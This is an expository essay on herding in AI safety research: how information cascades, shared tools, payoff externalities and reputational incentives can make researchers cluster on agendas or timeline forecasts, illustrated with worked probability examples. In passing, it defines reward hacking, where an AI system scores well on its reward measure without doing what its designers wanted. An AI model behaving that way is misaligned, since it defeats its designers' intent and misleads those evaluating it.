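# Herding on research agendas and forecasts in AI safety

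## What counts as herding in AI safety?

In economics, herding means moving one's choice or stated forecast toward those of other people and giving less weight to one's own information. Economists developed the idea to study investors and stock analysts, but *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) includes "what research to work on" among the ordinary decisions where people herd. AI safety researchers work on a limited set of programmes, and their forecasts of AI progress often move together. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, argues that research "coalesces around a few small clusters" in a community where groupthink may pass for truth. The article may be right, but people who reason well from the same evidence will also reach the same conclusions.

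### The field, its agendas and its forecasts

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from doing harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as making AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sorts the work into four areas: assessing risks, building safe systems, controlling those systems after release, and preparing society for failures. AI alignment is a narrower term. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses it for the problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values, even in the worst case.

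The field began with arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that very capable AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward measure without doing what its designers wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this history and adds that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, has heavily influenced the field's direction.

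Companies, non-profits, universities and governments all do AI safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its safety papers partly from a list of such organisations, including the AI company Anthropic, the non-profits Redwood Research and METR, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the UK AI Security Institute. Companies pay for their own teams. For everyone else, *Math for AI safety* (2026) names four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute. Transformer, which gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, reports that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so most organisations turn to private donors, very often ones with ties to effective altruism.

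A research agenda is a recognised programme of work with its own problem, methods and group of researchers. Five of them will come up repeatedly:

- Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computation itself.
- People who build evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.
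- Alignment training covers methods for changing a model's behaviour through training, such as rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.
- Robustness researchers try to keep a model behaving well when someone attacks it or when conditions change.
- Agent foundations is the mathematics and philosophy of goal-directed agents, and mostly does without experiments on current models.

Herding can also occur in forecasts. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability distribution over years. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Casper and colleagues define as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Others define AGI differently, so two timelines can disagree only because they concern different events.

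A prediction aggregate combines many forecasts into one, typically by taking the median. If five forecasters answer 2029, 2031, 2032, 2036 and 2050, the aggregate is 2032. Aggregates are appealing because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but they cancel out much less when everyone makes the same mistake.

Timelines also influence what researchers choose to work on. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. So if forecasts shift together across the field, research may too.

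### Clustering is not yet herding

Clustering means that many people make the same choice or give similar forecasts, whatever the cause. Herding requires that people be influenced by what others do. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing others' decisions but doesn't once she learns that they declined, or if she would not have invested but does once she learns that they did. Investors who all sell shares because interest rates rose are not herding by this test, since each would have sold anyway. Bikhchandani and Sharma call that "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient. In *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) make much the same distinction between "mere clustering" under a common outside influence and convergence that comes from people interacting.

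By itself, the counterfactual test classifies too many research choices as herding. Suppose someone joins an agenda because it now has colleagues, working code and competent reviewers. Other people's choices changed hers, since she would not have joined alone. But she has not disregarded anything she knows, and she could give her reasons in public without embarrassment.

Suppose she has spent three months on a method and found that its headline results do not hold up. Her finding is a private signal, meaning evidence or a judgement that one person has and others do not directly see. If she joins the agenda built on that method anyway, because everyone she respects has joined it, the field loses her evidence and her joining looks like another endorsement. This is the kind of herding that the clause about "one's own information" is meant to identify.

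### Five reasons to end up in the same place

The most innocent reason for researchers to agree is that they have seen the same evidence. When a striking experiment or a much stronger model comes out, everyone hears about it in the same week, and many people reach the same conclusion without copying each other. Such news is called a common shock.

Shared tools and data can also produce what looks like herding, even without any news. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine a country whose citizens may invest only at home, while foreigners may invest both there and abroad. When prospects abroad worsen, the foreigners all buy in that country and its citizens sell to them. An observer sees a herd of buyers and a herd of sellers, though each person has only responded to the options open to them. Access to AI models may sort safety researchers in a similar way. David Krueger, a professor at the University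 of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on state-of-the-art models. Those who stay outside will tend to pick questions they can answer with public models. A large grant programme also narrows researchers' options.

Forecasters also share data. Casper and colleagues describe a popular benchmark that grades AI systems on software tasks by how long the tasks take human professionals. If ten forecasters extrapolate from that benchmark, any flaw in it will affect all ten forecasts, even if the forecasters have never read each other's work.

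Researchers can also gain from working on what others work on. Economists call such gains payoff externalities, and the standard example is driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. A model by Brennan, summarised by Devenow and Welch, comes closer to research. Traders in it can pay to investigate a stock, but the price reflects what they learn only if enough other traders investigate too, so it is not worth investigating alone. Similarly, if nobody else works on a research agenda, nobody is around to check, cite or build on its results. Bikhchandani and Sharma set this cause aside as unimportant for herding in financial markets. It is probably important in research, and it need not hide anyone's private signal.

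People also learn from each other's choices. If three careful colleagues leave an agenda, they may well know something. Taken far enough, this becomes an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence because earlier choices seem more informative. Relying on colleagues is more tempting where direct checks are rare, as they seem to be in alignment. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to break the result) of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but if citing such checks were common, at least one of the ten would probably have done so.

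The last cause is reputation, because agreeing with others can make a person look more able to employers, funders or peers. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that an investment manager's employer can blame a shared mistake on bad luck, while a manager who errs alone looks incompetent. A manager unsure of her own ability therefore copies others, even when her own information favors a different choice. When standing out is better for their reputation, people exaggerate their differences instead, which economists call anti-herding.

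The social conditions for reputational pressure exist in AI safety. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. But people who share a building also hear the same news sooner and learn more from watching each other, so their closeness makes several of these causes more likely.

### Ten researchers, one agenda

Suppose ten researchers start the year working on several different agendas, and by December all ten work on interpretability. We would expect each possible cause of this shift to produce a different pattern.

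| Cause | Who moves first | Who follows | What happens when bad news arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Whoever sees the result first | Anyone the evidence reaches, including people unaware of the other moves | People leave at about the same time, and more of them if the news is strong |
| Shared tools or data | Those with early access or low switching costs | Others with the same access; people with different tools stay put | Doubts about the agenda move few people while the tools stay cheap; a flaw in the tools damages all the work at once |
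| Gains from company | A group, or a funder who can bring several people in together | Those whose work fits with the group's, faster as it grows | People stay despite their doubts, because leaving alone is costly |
| Learning from choices | The best informed | The less well informed, in quick succession | A small piece of public news can empty the agenda |
| Reputation | Someone with a secure standing, or with little to lose | People whose standing depends on the judgement of others | Private doubts build up until a respected person leaves, then many go |

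The row on learning draws on a model by Zhang, which Hirshleifer and Teoh describe. In it, investors choose when to act. Those with less precise information wait, and once the best-informed investor acts, the rest follow immediately. Such a cascade breaks easily because everyone in it can work out that it is based on what very few people know.

A case from banking suggests that concern for reputation can cause herding. Devenow and Welch describe Rajan's study of New England banks with mounting loan losses. For many quarters, the banks did not increase their reserves against those losses. Then one bank did, and almost all the others immediately followed. According to Rajan, the first announcement made it safer for the others to follow, because a bad quarter looks less damning when every bank has one. But Devenow and Welch suggest that a cascade may also help explain the episode.

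Bikhchandani and Sharma note that reputational herds are fragile for much the same reason as cascades, because the whole group may be following one person's signal. If the cluster of ten researchers collapses overnight, the collapse alone will not show whether an information cascade or reputational concerns held it together. It would help to know whether the trigger was new evidence about interpretability or just the departure of somebody important, though even a departure carries some information.

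### Why the cluster cannot explain itself

Someone who knows only that ten people moved cannot fill in any row of the table. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named this difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains it with a person and their mirror image. An observer who knew nothing of optics would see the two move together but could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Similarly, members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they face similar circumstances and were already alike before they met.

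AI safety has plenty of the second kind of similarity. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer. People who joined for the same reasons might well choose the same agenda without considering each other's choices. Manski proved that a researcher who does not already know which group people compare themselves with cannot infer it from their behaviour, and so cannot establish that social influence is present. For an interpretability researcher, that group might be an office, an employer, an online forum or the whole field.

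Closer agreement isn't stronger evidence of herding either. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite work by Nelson showing that behaviour is often less uniform under cascades than when all information is public, because people with full information all reach the right answer. Behaviour is more uniform under cascades than when each person knows only their own signal. The same degree of agreement can therefore look suspicious or healthy, depending on how much information the people involved could see.

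More evidence can help distinguish between the possible causes. Manski lists two sources besides observed behaviour: experiments that randomly assign people to groups, and people's own statements about why they act as they do. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest first removing the effect of public news and seeing whether any correlation remains. They think that if it does, the remaining causes will be hard to tell apart without data on what people privately expected. For the ten researchers, that would mean dated records of each move and each person's private opinion of interpretability, collected before the others' choices became known.

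### A strong claim and a weak one

The charge that people in AI safety herd can mean two different things. In its strong form, it means that concern for reputation makes researchers and forecasters suppress what they believe. For example, they might work on agendas they privately doubt, or publish timelines closer to the consensus than their own. This is a claim about motives, so agreement alone doesn't establish it. Supporting it requires evidence that people's private beliefs differ from their public conduct, and that concern for reputation explains the difference.

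The weak form is only the claim that views in the field are less independent than one would assume from their number. Any of the five causes, including the innocent ones, could make it true. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is as precise as that of about 1.8 independent ones, and the average of a thousand is as precise as that of slightly less than two.

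This happens even when people say exactly what they think, if they all trust the same flawed benchmark. Some correlation is almost certain in a field where people read the same papers and test the same models, so the main question for the weak claim is how large that correlation is.

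## How can sensible people settle together on a wrong view?

People can go wrong together even when all of them say what they believe and no flawed benchmark misleads them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently explained how. In both models, people choose one after another and see what earlier people chose. They often settle on the wrong option even though they want only to choose correctly, with no liking for conformity and no reputation to gain by agreeing.

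Banerjee illustrates this with 100 diners and two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, at 51 percent. Each diner also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A happens to arrive first and goes there. The next diner infers the first one's tip, which cancels her own, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the diner behind her learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All 100 eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee's everyday examples of this kind of influence include academics who choose a topic because it is "hot".

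### A worked example

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to join a new agenda. Beforehand, the agenda is equally likely to be worth joining or a dead end. Each researcher has privately reached a verdict on it that is right with probability 2/3. Everyone sees who has joined and who has stayed out, but nobody sees anyone else's verdict. A researcher who finds joining and staying out equally good tosses a coin.

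Ruth goes first. She has only her own verdict, so she follows it, and everyone can infer it from what she does.

Suppose Ruth joins and Tom is next. If his verdict is favourable, he joins too. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels Ruth's, and he tosses the coin. Tom's joining is weaker evidence than Ruth's because he may have joined on a coin toss.

Vera sees that both Ruth and Tom have joined. If the agenda is worth joining, Ruth joins with probability 2/3, and Tom then joins with probability 5/6 (a 2/3 chance of a favourable verdict, plus half of the remaining 1/3), so the probability that both join is 5/9. If the agenda is a dead end, Ruth joins with probability 1/3 and Tom then joins with probability 2/3, so the probability that both join is 2/9. Before Vera considers her own verdict, the odds are therefore 5 to 2 that the agenda is worth joining. An unfavourable verdict would only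 halve those odds to 5 to 4, so she should join whatever her own verdict is.

Vera's choice therefore doesn't depend on what she found, and an information cascade has begun. The next researcher knows this, so they learn nothing from Vera's joining and face the same odds of 5 to 2, as does everyone after them. Even if ten thousand people join, their choices will reveal only Ruth's verdict and partial evidence of Tom's.

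How often is the cascade wrong? Suppose the agenda really is worth joining. The table gives the chances for the first two choices.

| Ruth and Tom | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 5/9 | A correct cascade |
| Both stay out | 2/9 | A wrong cascade |
| One joins, one stays out | 2/9 | Vera starts afresh |

When Ruth and Tom split, their verdicts must have differed, so they cancel out and Vera is in the position Ruth was in. If *W* is the probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms, then *W* = 2/9 + (2/9)*W*, which gives *W* = 2/7, or about 29 percent. The answer is the same if the agenda is a dead end. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 1/3 of the time.

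For verdicts with accuracy *p*, the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the probability of a correct cascade as *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], which is 5/7 when *p* = 2/3. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that no cascade has started after ten researchers have chosen is (2/9)⁵, or about one in 1,800.

### What the field never learns

Watching other people's choices cuts the error rate from 33 percent to 29 percent, however long the queue grows. If Ruth, Tom and Vera had shown each other their verdicts and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong 7 times in 27, or 26 percent of the time. So three people who pool their evidence do better than a thousand who only watch each other. Nine people who pooled their verdicts would be wrong about 14 percent of the time, and a hundred less than one time in a thousand. A hundred people in a cascade have just as much evidence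 between them, but they don't share it.

A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), compares the benefit of seeing past choices with the benefit of seeing all past evidence. In this simple model, seeing only the choices always gives less than half the benefit of seeing all the evidence, and it gives a seventh when verdicts are right 2/3 of the time.

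Vera has done nothing wrong, since joining is her best choice. But if she had followed her own verdict, everyone behind her would have learned what it was. Banerjee calls this loss to later people a "herd externality". The loss can be so large that people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

A field can be wrong more often when the expert who goes first is slightly better than the rest. Suppose Ruth's verdicts are right 70 percent of the time and everyone else's are still right 2/3 of the time. Tom should now follow Ruth even when his own verdict differs from hers, so the cascade starts with him and the whole field is wrong 30 percent of the time. That is slightly more than the 29 percent when Ruth was no better than the rest, because Tom's verdict no longer affects anything.

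The field's verdict also becomes less reliable if forming a view takes work. Once Ruth has joined, Tom's own investigation could at most bring him to even odds, so it isn't worth even an afternoon of his time. He copies Ruth without investigating, and so does everyone else, which leaves the field exactly as reliable as one person.

Evidence on whether people behave like this is mixed. The survey cites research in which patients refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. In laboratory games, though, people seem to follow others too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, though the exact threshold is open to dispute. Someone who wanted only to be right would switch whenever those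 odds were better than even. Vera's odds were only 5 to 4, so a typical player in her place would have stuck with her own verdict. That would have made her slightly more likely to be wrong, but it would have helped everyone who chose after her. If everyone in the example used the 2 to 1 rule, a cascade would need a lead of three choices instead of two, and it would be wrong only 1/9 of the time.

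### Why a long cascade breaks easily

After Ruth and Tom have joined, it is rational to be 5/7, or 71 percent, confident that the agenda is worth joining. That confidence stays the same no matter how many others join, so it doesn't take much to change people's behaviour.

Suppose that a thousand researchers have joined, and then someone publishes an unfavourable result that is exactly as reliable as one private verdict. The odds that the agenda is sound fall from 5:2 to 5:4. A newcomer with an unfavourable verdict now faces odds of 5:8 and stays out, while one with a favourable verdict joins, so newcomers' choices reveal their verdicts again. If the agenda is a dead end, the chance that newcomers switch to staying out for good is 4/7. If the agenda is sound and the published result was misleading, the chance is 1/7. An unfavourable result with a reliability just above 5/9, only slightly better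 than chance, would be enough to make newcomers use their own verdicts again.

Occasional public news can therefore greatly reduce the risk that a group settles on a wrong view. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a queue of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without public news, the queue ends in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. If an average of one public signal, no more accurate than a private one, arrives over the whole queue, that rises to 86 percent. With an average of ten, it rises to 98 percent.

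A cascade can also break because people suspect that circumstances have changed, even if they haven't. The survey gives an example in which, after 100 people have chosen, there is a 5 percent chance that the right answer has switched. That possibility makes the next person consult her own signal, and the crowd reverses its choice more than 9 percent of the time. New AI models regularly give safety researchers reason to wonder whether an agenda still makes sense, so pure cascades in the field may not last long.

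If researchers stay with an agenda through repeated bad news, something other than a simple cascade is probably keeping them there, such as benefits from working on the same agenda as others or penalties for departing from it.

### Coarse choices and graded forecasts

The cascade began because Vera could only join or stay out. Suppose everyone instead had to state the probability that the agenda is worth joining. Ruth's verdict is favourable, so she says 67 percent. Tom's is also favourable, so he says 80 percent; with an unfavourable verdict he would have said 50 percent. Vera's is unfavourable, so she says 67 percent. Anyone who reads "67, 80, 67" can work out all three verdicts. Each new number adds a verdict to the public record, and the stated probability eventually approaches the truth.

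Banerjee makes the point more generally. If people take turns guessing an unknown quantity and lose more the further off they are, their guesses converge on the right value. This kind of herding requires people with different evidence to make the same choice.

The model therefore fits the choice of an agenda better than it fits a numerical forecast. A doctoral student picks one topic and a job applicant takes one job, whether they are 55 percent or 95 percent convinced. But a timeline forecaster can respond to a small change in belief by moving her median by a year. Grants fall in between, since a funder with doubts can give less money.

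However, graded answers have to be fine enough to reflect the evidence. The survey measures the typical distance between the crowd's final answer and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. When signals are right 70 percent of the time, going from three possible answers to five cuts that distance from 0.5 to less than 0.2. When signals are right only 51 percent of the time, people with 49 possible answers do no better than people with three. So if a forecaster publishes only round years, evidence that should shift her timeline by two months won't show in her forecast. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, found that herds return when investors who can invest any amount can also choose when to invest. Similarly, a forecaster who waits to hear from others publishes nothing for them to learn from in the meantime.

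The model may also not fit agenda choice well, because academics get credit for being first, which makes an uncrowded topic more attractive. When Banerjee adds a larger prize for the first person to find the right option, it takes a bigger crowd to start a herd. But if the prize is only moderately larger, there is still plenty of herding, and a big enough crowd can outweigh the prize.

Researchers also see how an agenda turns out, while Vera saw only who had joined. That should help, but it may not be enough. The survey describes a choice between one option that yields either +1 or −1 and another that yields either +2 or −2. If early signals favour the first option and it yields +1, everyone may stick with it, and nobody will find out if the other would have yielded +2. Researchers could similarly stay with an agenda that reliably produces decent papers and leave a better one untried.

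### Published reasons and borrowed opinions

The biggest difference between researchers and diners is that researchers publish their reasons. If every verdict in the example were public, newcomers could count them, and no wrong cascade could last. Open argument helps to correct wrong cascades in AI safety in a similar way. A researcher who spends three months finding that a method's headline results do not hold up can break a cascade by publishing the finding, even if no one else does.

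Wrong cascades can still form when people share some of their reasons. In one version of the model, each person learns the private signal of the person directly ahead, yet wrong cascades form and can last forever, because people pass on their own evidence but not the evidence they heard from others. Reading and checking an argument also takes time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the survey that if asking a predecessor for her reasons takes even a little time or effort, people eventually stop asking and copy her choice. Checks seem to be scarce in alignment, judging by Navaie's ten papers.

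So far we have assumed that everyone knows how little a cascade reveals, which limits how badly they can go wrong. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, prove that if two possibilities start out equally likely, rational people can be at least 99 percent sure of the wrong one no more than about 1 percent of the time. A rational cascade can be wrong often, as in the example, but its members are then only moderately confident, so it can't explain a field full of people who are often both sure and wrong.

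Eyster and Rabin propose that people treat every earlier choice as an independent judgement. Someone who sees ten researchers join an agenda may count ten favourable verdicts and put the odds at 1,024 to 1, when the correct odds are still 5 to 2. An unfavourable result that would have reopened the question for Vera only lowers this person's odds to 512 to 1. This double counting makes people more confident and makes the cascade last longer.

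Publishing finely graded forecasts does not prevent this mistake. Suppose Ruth publishes a forecast, and Tom sensibly combines it with his own evidence before publishing his. If Vera treats the two forecasts as independent, she counts Ruth's evidence twice. If later forecasters do the same, the fourth counts it four times, once from Ruth, once from Tom and twice from Vera. The tenth gives Ruth's evidence 256 times the weight of their own.

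Eyster and Rabin simulated naive forecasters, who treat each earlier forecast as an independent opinion, in a setting where people who reason correctly always learn the truth eventually. About 11 percent of the time, the naive forecasters became practically certain of the wrong answer. By the tenth position in the sequence, 11 percent of naive forecasters gave the truth a probability of 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of rational forecasters. AI timelines would be open to the same error if forecasters partly defer to one another and their readers count every published number as a fresh opinion.

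## When does reputation reward agreement, and when does it reward standing out?

Everyone in the cascade models wants only to be right, but people with careers also want to look able. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that this wish alone can lead a manager to copy another's investment and ignore substantial evidence of her own. Copying can be rational for the manager even though it deprives others of evidence they could have used.

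Their model has two managers, each of whom is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each privately receives a signal about whether an investment will pay off. Able managers' signals contain information and tend to match, because able people are looking at the same facts, while less able managers see only noise. The first manager decides whether to invest, and the second sees that decision before making her own. Once everyone knows how the investment turned out, employers revise their opinions of both managers, and the managers care only about those opinions. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) works through the simplest case, in which two able managers always see the same signal. They can still both be wrong, since some events mislead every competent person.

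### Why agreement looks like ability

Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all see the same signal, and each of the others sees the toss of a fair coin. Iris reports first and Omar second, and for now both report honestly.

Both are able with probability 1/4, in which case they always agree. Otherwise at least one of them is reporting a coin toss, so they agree half the time. The probability of agreement is therefore 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. The probability that they agree and Omar is able is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, where 1/8 is the probability that only Omar is able and Iris's coin matches his signal. So if they agree, the chance that Omar is able is 3/8 divided by 5/8, or 0.6. If they disagree, it is 1/8 divided by 3/8, or 1/3.

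An employer who knows nothing about investments and has not yet seen how this one turned out should therefore think better of Omar for agreeing with Iris. The effect is larger if Iris already has a strong reputation. If employers are 90 percent sure that she is able, agreeing with her raises their estimate of the chance that Omar is able from 50 to 66 percent, and contradicting her lowers it to 9 percent.

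Employers learn more when the outcome arrives. If able managers' signals are right 80 percent of the time, and Iris and Omar are again equally likely to be able, employers should put the chance that Omar is able at:

| | Omar was right | Omar was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Iris agreed with him | 65% | 46% |
| Iris disagreed with him | 53% | 13% |

Omar's reputation falls by 37 points if he alone is wrong, but by only four if Iris is wrong too, because employers can then blame bad luck. Being right alone does him little good, because the disagreement shows that at least one of them was probably guessing, and guesses are right half the time. If able managers are right less than 75 percent of the time, Omar's reputation is better when he and Iris are both wrong than when he alone is right.

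### How honest reporting breaks down

Suppose Omar's signal contradicts Iris's. He has no reason to think he is more able than she is, so he thinks they are equally likely to be right. If he reports honestly, he can expect employers' opinion of him to average 33 percent. He copies Iris instead, because he can expect an average of about 56 percent if employers still take him to be honest.

Employers will eventually realise that Omar, the second manager, always copies. They then learn nothing from his agreement and leave their opinion of him at 50 percent. But dissent would still hurt him, because they would assume that his signal contradicted Iris's and lower their opinion of him to 33 percent. He gains nothing on average by copying, since his reputation would also have averaged 50 percent if he had reported honestly, and his evidence is lost. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that any later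 managers will imitate Iris too, even if most of their signals contradict hers.

Omar invests, as someone in an information cascade might, but he need not believe that investing is the right choice. Suppose the project would either gain $1 million or lose $1.5 million. After a favourable signal, Iris thinks it 65 percent likely to succeed, so she expects to gain $125,000 and invests. Omar, whose signal is unfavourable, thinks success and failure equally likely, so he expects to lose $250,000. He would decline if the money were his own, but he invests because it is his employer's and his reputation is at stake.

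### Herding without shared mistakes

In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the paper's result does not require able managers to make the same mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. The original model assumed that a manager learns nothing about her own ability from her signal. In the symmetric case, this holds only if the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail before anyone looks into it.

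To see why that matters, suppose that able managers make their mistakes independently. Once the outcome is known, employers can judge Omar just by whether he was right. Their estimate of the chance that he is able rises to 62 percent if he was right and falls to 29 percent if he was wrong, so he wants to report whichever answer is more likely to be correct. If the project started at even odds and his signal conflicts with Iris's, the two cancel out and he has nothing to gain by lying. But if it started with a 55 percent chance of success and Iris reports a favourable signal, his unfavourable one only brings the chance back down to 55 percent. Copying Iris then gives him an expected reputation of 47 percent, against 43 percent for honesty, so he copies her.

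The gap is small, but it arises without any special assumption about shared mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if managers have independent signals and enough of them decide in turn, a herd eventually forms whatever the starting odds. They also point out that reputational herding and cascades lead to the same choices in some simple cases. In those cases, an outsider who sees only the choices could not tell whether people believe in what they are doing.

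People who care about their reputation usually still reveal some of what they know. In *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), an expert who wants to seem accurate typically doesn't want to report her private information truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of it. For example, a forecaster might be able to convey that she expects something sooner than most people do, but not how much sooner.

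### Weak forecasters and average managers

Cascades mostly disappear when people can state a precise number, but reputation can distort precise numbers too. *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) models the earnings forecasts that stock analysts publish. In the model, analysts' forecasts are closer to prior expectations, and to forecasts other analysts have already announced, than their own information justifies.

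Trueman's analysts, unlike Omar, know something about their own ability. A surprising signal is more likely to be wrong when a weak analyst receives it, so weak analysts have more reason to hide it. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a simple case in which forecasters know their own ability perfectly. Able forecasters always report honestly, while weak ones sometimes replace a surprising signal with the expected one to appear able.

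Most people know their own ability only roughly. Ottaviani and Sørensen, building on work by Avery and Chevalier, calculate how much self-knowledge is enough to stop the herding. In the example where half of managers are able and all able managers see the same signal, Omar would need private reasons to believe that his chance of being able is above 2/3. If able managers instead made independent mistakes and were right 80 percent of the time, 55 percent would be enough. Above these thresholds, contradicting Iris becomes a way to show confidence, so some less promising managers also contradict her against their better judgement. This is called anti-herding.

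In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995), average managers herd the most. They stick to the industry's standard method even when a new one offers better odds. Suppose an employer fires anyone who scores below 40, luck can move any manager's score up or down by 20 points, and the new method adds 2 points on average. Luck affects everyone who uses the standard method in much the same way, so the employer can compare them and remove most of it, leaving an error of only 5 points. The employer can't do this for a manager who is alone in using the new method, so the error stays at 20 points.

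| Manager's ability | Possible scores, standard method | Possible scores, new method | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 or 85 | 62 or 102 | New, since the job is safe either way |
| 50 | 45 or 55 | 32 or 72 | Standard, since the new method risks the job |
| 30 | 25 or 35 | 12 or 52 | New, since it offers the only chance of keeping the job |

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, Omar copies Iris to keep his employer unsure of his ability, whereas Zwiebel's average manager conforms because an accurate assessment will save her job. Someone may choose an established research topic for either reason, to make her ability harder to judge or to work where a committee can easily see that she is competent.

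### When standing out pays

Reputation can also make people too bold. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996), a manager wants to seem like a fast learner. People with good information should respond strongly to it, so early on the manager exaggerates what he has learned and makes large changes. Later he becomes too conservative, because changing course would suggest that his earlier information was poor. A forecaster with the same motive might start with a striking number and then defend it for years.

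Standing out is also worthwhile if ability is more valuable when it is rare. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is worth most when he is the only able one, and find that the second expert will contradict the first if that premium is large enough. In the example with Iris and Omar, when they agree, there is a 40 percent chance that both are able and a 20 percent chance that only Omar is. When they disagree, there is a 1/3 chance that only Omar is able and no chance that both are. If employers judge him before the outcome is known, disagreement is better for him if being the only able expert is worth more than three times as much as being one of two. He would then contradict Iris even when he privately agreed with her, so others would learn nothing about his signal, just as when he copies her.

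Contests have a similar effect. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information and know what the others will predict. Some customers follow their accuracy closely, while others use forecasts only occasionally and choose whoever did best last time.

Suppose ten forecasters agree that an AI system will first pass some test in 2028 with probability 50 percent, in 2029 with probability 30 percent and in 2030 with probability 20 percent. Everyone who names the right year gets an equal share of a prize. If all ten name 2028, each can expect 5 percent of the prize, and anyone who switches to 2029 can expect 30 percent. They stop switching when five name 2028, three name 2029 and two name 2030, because each can then expect 10 percent. A reader would think the forecasters disagreed, although they all hold the same beliefs.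 If they were rewarded only for accuracy, all ten would publish the same forecast, and it would be a mistake to call that herding.

Laster and colleagues tested the idea on forecasts of US economic growth published in a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who depend on publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which mostly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. The independents also made the largest errors. These results fit the theory, but the type of employer explained only about 10 percent of the variation in distance from the consensus. Some bold forecasters may also have sincerely trusted their own methods too much.

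Laster and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility they call the "Rolodex hypothesis". Journalists like to have someone to call for an extreme view, so a forecaster can benefit from being a reliable optimist or pessimist without ever being right. Such a forecaster would always stay on the same side of the consensus, while one trying to win a contest would go wherever there are too few forecasts.

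Publishing forecasters' names could strengthen either the motive to stand out or the motive to agree. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, suggest that a named forecaster has more to gain from an extreme prediction that turns out to be right, but also more reason to stay close to other forecasts when she has only quickly updated her own. Some central banks keep their survey participants anonymous for this reason.

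### Which incentives does AI safety have?

Going by the models, the first thing to look at is how soon people learn who was right. Suppose Omar has strong extra evidence against Iris's view, and employers don't know about it. If they wait for the outcome before judging him, and able managers are right 80 percent of the time, contradicting her is better for his reputation once he is about 88 percent sure that she is wrong. If they judge him earlier, they put the chance that he is able at 33 percent if he disagrees and 60 percent if he agrees, however sure he is. The student paper *How will they fare on "Judgment Day"?* (Oprea, 2016) uses the same contrast to compare professions, which differ in how much weight outcomes get relative to comparisons with colleagues' actions.

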